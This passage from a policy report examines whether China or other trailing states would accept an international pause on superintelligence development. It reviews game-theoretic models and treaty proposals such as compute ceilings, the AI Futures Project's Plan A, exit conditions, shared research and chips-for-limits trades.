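The other factor is the cost of monitoring. A country that keeps less control under the pause has more to gain by cheating, so inspectors have to watch it more closely, and in Gan's game both countries pay for the inspectors. With these costs included, at Gan's original race risk, a country that expected half of the control in a race would have to keep about 43 percent at the start of the pause and 47 percent after a year. By month 18.9 it would need the full 50 percent, so the agreement in Gan's example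 breaks down then. The trailing state could therefore give up a lot of control for a self-enforcing pause, but very little for one that needed expensive policing. Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring would keep the original agreement going until month 31.8.

Greater danger can make an agreement harder to keep. The pause Gan describes holds because each country threatens to resume racing if it catches the other cheating. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than carry out the threat, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

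All these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured the risk of catastrophe in a race, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The percentages show roughly how much each belief matters, but a Chinese negotiator could not tell which row of the table is right.

### A game about a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues study a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI if it wins. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at *W* = 0 it does as well as the winner. If the winner loses control, both states suffer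 a loss of *C*.

A state whose rival is pausing will pause too if *C* is high enough. Roussel and colleagues derive the threshold. In one of the cases they plot, it is about 5.2 × *W* × *P* − 1, where *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both states behave alike. The table gives some examples, in multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Winner's advantage | Threshold for two equal states | For a leader with a 73% chance | For a trailing state with a 27% chance |
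|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 |

Every threshold falls when the winner's advantage is smaller, because a state that can live with losing will be willing to stop at a lower fear of catastrophe. This bears on the premise that a position held under a limit turns into lasting power. A trailing state has less reason to object to being held in second place if second place is tolerable.

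The trailing state must fear catastrophe much more than the leader does before it will pause. It will probably lose if both pause, so it has more to gain from racing while the leader waits. Roussel and colleagues use the term "Subversion" for when the leader pauses and the trailing state does not. Dodge and Hochberg expect roughly this of China, though the model includes no inspectors and no penalty for continuing to race.

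This game shares Gan's questionable assumption that each state's chance of winning is the same whether both race or both pause. The assumption can be relaxed here too, again with this report's own arithmetic. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a race, and losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good (*C* = 1). If the winner takes everything, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.275, so the state should accept a pause that leaves it at least a 28 percent chance of winning. At *W* = 0.7, it needs only about 15 percent. The first figure is close to the 29 percent from Gan's payoffs at the same race risk, though this is partly luck, because the two models value survival and control differently. In both models, however, a state can rationally accept a considerable loss of position even when the danger is well below Gan's 40 percent.

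Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite mostly open letters by researchers, polls of Americans, and Western governments' new safety institutes. Little of this evidence bears on what Chinese leaders believe, and the trailing state's threshold for accepting a pause is the harder one to reach. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing may value winning less than Washington fears, which would make a pause easier for it to accept. But it may also doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, in which case it would see little danger for a pause to prevent.

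## Treaty terms proposed to meet the objection

Negotiators can do little about how dangerous Beijing thinks superintelligence is, but they can change what China would get by signing. Recent proposals offer trailing states room to grow, a way out of the agreement, a say in running it, or a share of the results.

### A ceiling that leaves room to catch up

A common ceiling on AI training leaves a trailing state room to advance only if that state starts below it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that every member ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so China has already passed the ceiling. China and the United States would both stop training large models but keep using the ones they have. The best American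 models are better than the best Chinese ones, so the agreement would come close to freezing the existing gap.

The draft bans research that advances general AI in order to keep the ceiling enforceable. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, so after five years of open research a training run 243 times smaller could produce an equally dangerous model, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. But the ban also prevents a trailing state from catching up by finding better algorithms, which is its best remaining route. The draft lists the American technological lead among the things the agreement would give up. The agreement would give up any future lead, and after decades the present one might hardly matter, but the present lead would survive the first few years.

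The AI Futures Project offers China more. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, and *A short summary of AI 2040* describe the main steps:

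1. Each country declares its data centres, and all training of new models stops while they negotiate.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The plan's estimate is that they could find 98.5 percent of them.
3. In the early 2030s companies start training again, below a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time.
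4. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of top human experts and set these AIs to work on making stronger ones safe.
5. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, development continues towards superintelligence.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the shares of compute that the scenario implies. The last column follows from Forethought's estimate that the world's total compute grows about 10,000-fold.

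| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | about 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| All others | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

The United States would go from having ten times as much compute as China to less than twice as much, which would narrow the gap rather than freeze it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners expect China to agree partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China sees itself as losing. China leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and power plants, and may not believe that a lag of about eight months in AI is fatal. One of the planners replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling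 behind generally wants one more. That seems right, but it means the tie would appeal least to China if it expected to close the gap by itself, which is when it would object to a freeze.

### An end date or agreed exit conditions

A limit that ends is less likely to turn a temporary lead into lasting power. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified when it would have achieved its purpose and would therefore end. Their terms for ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave.

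Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap on compute, covering rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

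Each possible condition has a weakness:

- A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies can spend the last year preparing to race.
- A panel of experts can judge the danger itself, but governments may not share its view of which dangers matter.
- A period without AI accidents is also a possible test, but anyone who wants the limits to continue can cause an accident.
- If the condition is a joint global AI project that must include a particular state, that state can keep the limits in force by staying out.

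Finke argues that if the gap were larger than the assumed seven months, the parties could choose conditions that follow the real danger more closely, even if these were harder to verify and had no precedent. This assumes that the leading state cares mainly about the danger. A trailing state would probably reach the opposite conclusion. The leader could dispute for years whether "adequate preparedness" had been achieved, so the further behind a state is, the more it should want a date or a test that it can check for itself.

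The agreement's end is also risky for a state with fewer chips. If the talks fail in the fifth year, a race is likely, and the leader would start it with more compute. Unlike the states without nuclear weapons in 1995, a trailing state would have little leverage if the leader were content to let the agreement lapse. An early end date therefore helps China only if it can build up before then.

The other two proposals set no firm end date. The draft agreement might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving problems in alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Plan A lets its pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An open-ended pause is much easier for China to accept if it has 20 percent of the world's compute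 than if it has 8 percent.

### A share of control

A seat on the governing body addresses a trailing state's complaint about exclusion and protects it from later changes to the rules. Under the draft agreement, China would have this protection from the start. The arrangement would require the United States to share decisions with its main rival and let in inspectors who might learn its secrets.

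Other states would get much less. The draft anticipates adding those with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" to the council, but ideally only a few, so that members can change the rules quickly. The rest might receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused to join would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions, and members could go further to stop a state that tried to build superintelligence. The draft does give one reason to take these states seriously: if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years.

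A council of two can easily deadlock. Plan A would therefore ban a practice everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives in. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to get something better than this, and that any tie-breaking rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. The planner who replied thought bargaining with good information was still an improvement on the present, and invited better ideas.

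A simple rule would keep the ceiling where it is unless both sides agree to raise it. But a trailing state below the ceiling could then refuse every increase until it had caught up, and the United States would anticipate this.

### Shared research and benefits

A leading state can compensate a trailing one for accepting limits by sharing some of its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models such a bargain between two states. Over many periods, each state does research and accumulates knowledge at an unpredictable rate. Some discoveries turn out to harm both states. The first to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In each period the leader may share some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research.

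To persuade a laggard to stop racing, the leader can share new results each year instead of paying money. Suppose the leader has 100 units of knowledge and gains 10 a year, while the laggard has 60 and stops. If the leader offers only yearly payments, the gap grows from 40 to 90 in five years. The laggard can then no longer threaten to resume the race, so the leader can stop paying, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race. If the leader instead passes on 10 units of results a year, the gap stays at 40 and the laggard can still threaten to resume the race. This bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

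Whether the leader and a laggard can strike a bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. If everyday advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out when the laggard is far enough behind. If those advances are worth more and the final prize is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. When the rewards of being first are high, a bargain is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, probably because a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning. Stafford and Trager do not work out how to measure research gains in practice, so it is impossible to tell from their model whether a seven-month gap is within that range.

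China would have a serious complaint about this deal, because the United States would keep developing more advanced AI. The deal resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building weapons, except that the United States would still be working towards the AI equivalent of the bomb. The sharing seems more useful as an addition to a limit on both sides.

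Plan A's planners recommend publishing nearly all frontier research, including code, while keeping the models' weights secret. Publication would let companies in other countries catch up, which the planners consider a benefit because it makes a global dictatorship less likely. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under this policy, compared with 47 percent if auditors released only edited reports and 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed data centres. The planners accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation, which outside experts could help to correct. They expect the leading American companies and much of the executive branch to oppose publication.

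### Chips in return for limits

China could ask for looser export controls in return for accepting a limit, so that it could buy enough chips to reach the ceiling. Plan A in effect includes such a trade, since the two governments would license chip sales together. The export controls in the draft agreement are aimed mainly at states outside it, so a state could escape them by joining.

The United States would lose most of its advantage in compute, which Anthropic wants it to keep. In Gan's model, more Chinese chips also shorten the time available to detect cheating.

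The trade could fail because the two concessions are hard to make simultaneously. China could take delivery of the chips and then break the limit, or the United States could stop deliveries once China had opened its data centres to inspectors. Selling the chips in instalments, and only to monitored data centres, would reduce how much either side could lose at once. The chips could also be designed to need regular permission from the other country to keep running, as in Plan A, if Beijing could be persuaded to trust them.

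### Promises not to use the lead

The leader could also keep its lead and promise not to abuse it. This addresses the premise that a superior position becomes lasting power, and it appears to require the fewest concessions from Washington. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a government that feared for its survival might attack first.

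Patell and Guest distinguish measures that leave a government worse off if it breaks a promise from measures that make breaking it difficult or impossible. A public pledge is the first kind because it puts the government's reputation at stake, but a state about to gain overwhelming power might not care much about its reputation. An aggressive government could make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough, and ignore it. Even a sincere government may be replaced, or change its mind once domination becomes possible. The reversals in American chip policy give Beijing reason to worry about this.

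Stronger measures would have to limit what American AI systems or officials could do. Patell and Guest discuss rules requiring models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents AIs from having certain capabilities. They consider the most effective mechanisms speculative, partly because some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

They are more optimistic if a rival is unsure that AI can give anyone decisive power, or that the United States would want to use it. Restraint then only has to reduce its fear somewhat, and only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength. This reassurance is useful, but it would leave China behind, so it is better suited to a government that fears attack than to one that wants parity.

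### The case against letting others catch up

The terms that help China most also bring it closer to being able to build superintelligence. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but warns that if the deal broke down, the result could be worse than if nobody had tried it. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes this about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks with 2033's compute and less than a day with 2040's. More countries would also be able to start one.

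Plan A tries to prevent this with a threat of mutual destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if it caught the other cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China attacked, China would also lose its own data centres and much of its new industry. Each country would be left with old chips from storage, in roughly the proportions of 2030. That would restore the American lead, with China's compute falling from about half of America's to a tenth.

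Forethought is right about the speed, but most of the added speed comes from the growth in total compute, not from its distribution. If the United States had stayed at its 2030 level while China built up to match it, the world total would have less than doubled. Forethought suggests stopping the construction of chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly. That would be safer in this respect, but it would hold China at a tenth of American compute, so the objection would apply in full.

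Having more capable states also raises the risk that one will secretly break the agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 2 percent chance of doing so each year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does is 33 percent with two capable states and 64 percent with five. Each new capable state also has to trust the others to stop a violator it cannot stop alone.

The other half of the counter-argument is that the leader would have no reason to sign, and Plan A's planners are not confident that it would. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually put the chance of the plan happening at 3 to 15 percent, and the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. Friedman objects that a shared interest in avoiding disaster does not by itself give each side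 an incentive to keep a bargain.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, respond to the general claim that a leader gains nothing by stopping. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then rivals might go to war to prevent it, and a government that lost control of it would face something stronger than any army. They conclude that the leader should prefer verified restraint on both sides to a race, and race only if it expects the other side to. This is a good reason to give up superintelligence but a weaker reason to let China catch up below that level, and they note that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

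How much the leader would have to concede depends on what each side expects from a race. With Gan's payoffs and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a leader that expects 70 percent of the control over AI needs to keep at least 48 percent under a pause, and a follower that expects 30 percent needs at least 10 percent. That leaves 42 percent to bargain over. If each side expects 70 percent for itself, only 4 percent is left, and the cost of inspections could easily use that up.

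### What suits China and what suits states far behind

The terms that would help China most are a ceiling well above its present level and the chips to reach it. China would get a leading seat in any serious agreement anyway, so Washington concedes little by offering one. An end date for the limits, with a test that Chinese experts can check, would also help if China has built up its compute by then. Published American research would probably help China less than chips, because it already learns a good deal from American models.

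A state such as Bangladesh needs access to existing AI rather than room to develop frontier models, and it needs some assurance that nobody will cut off that access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that in June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. A treaty that promised access would need to specify who could suspend it and on what grounds.

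Richer states outside the two leaders might prefer to build their own frontier AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint project for them, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Brookings points out that no such coalition could match American spending. And under a pause, the United States and China would be trying to prevent new frontier projects, so these states would probably have to settle for a part in a project that both leaders supervised.

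Plan A is fairly generous to the rest of the world in material terms. Astral Codex Ten says other countries would get data centres on their territory, use of the AIs and a share of the wealth the AIs create, though it describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which many developing countries rely on. The planner who answered the critical review wrote that Plan A would still work without that ban. Dropping it would be a much smaller concession for Washington than giving China parity in chips.
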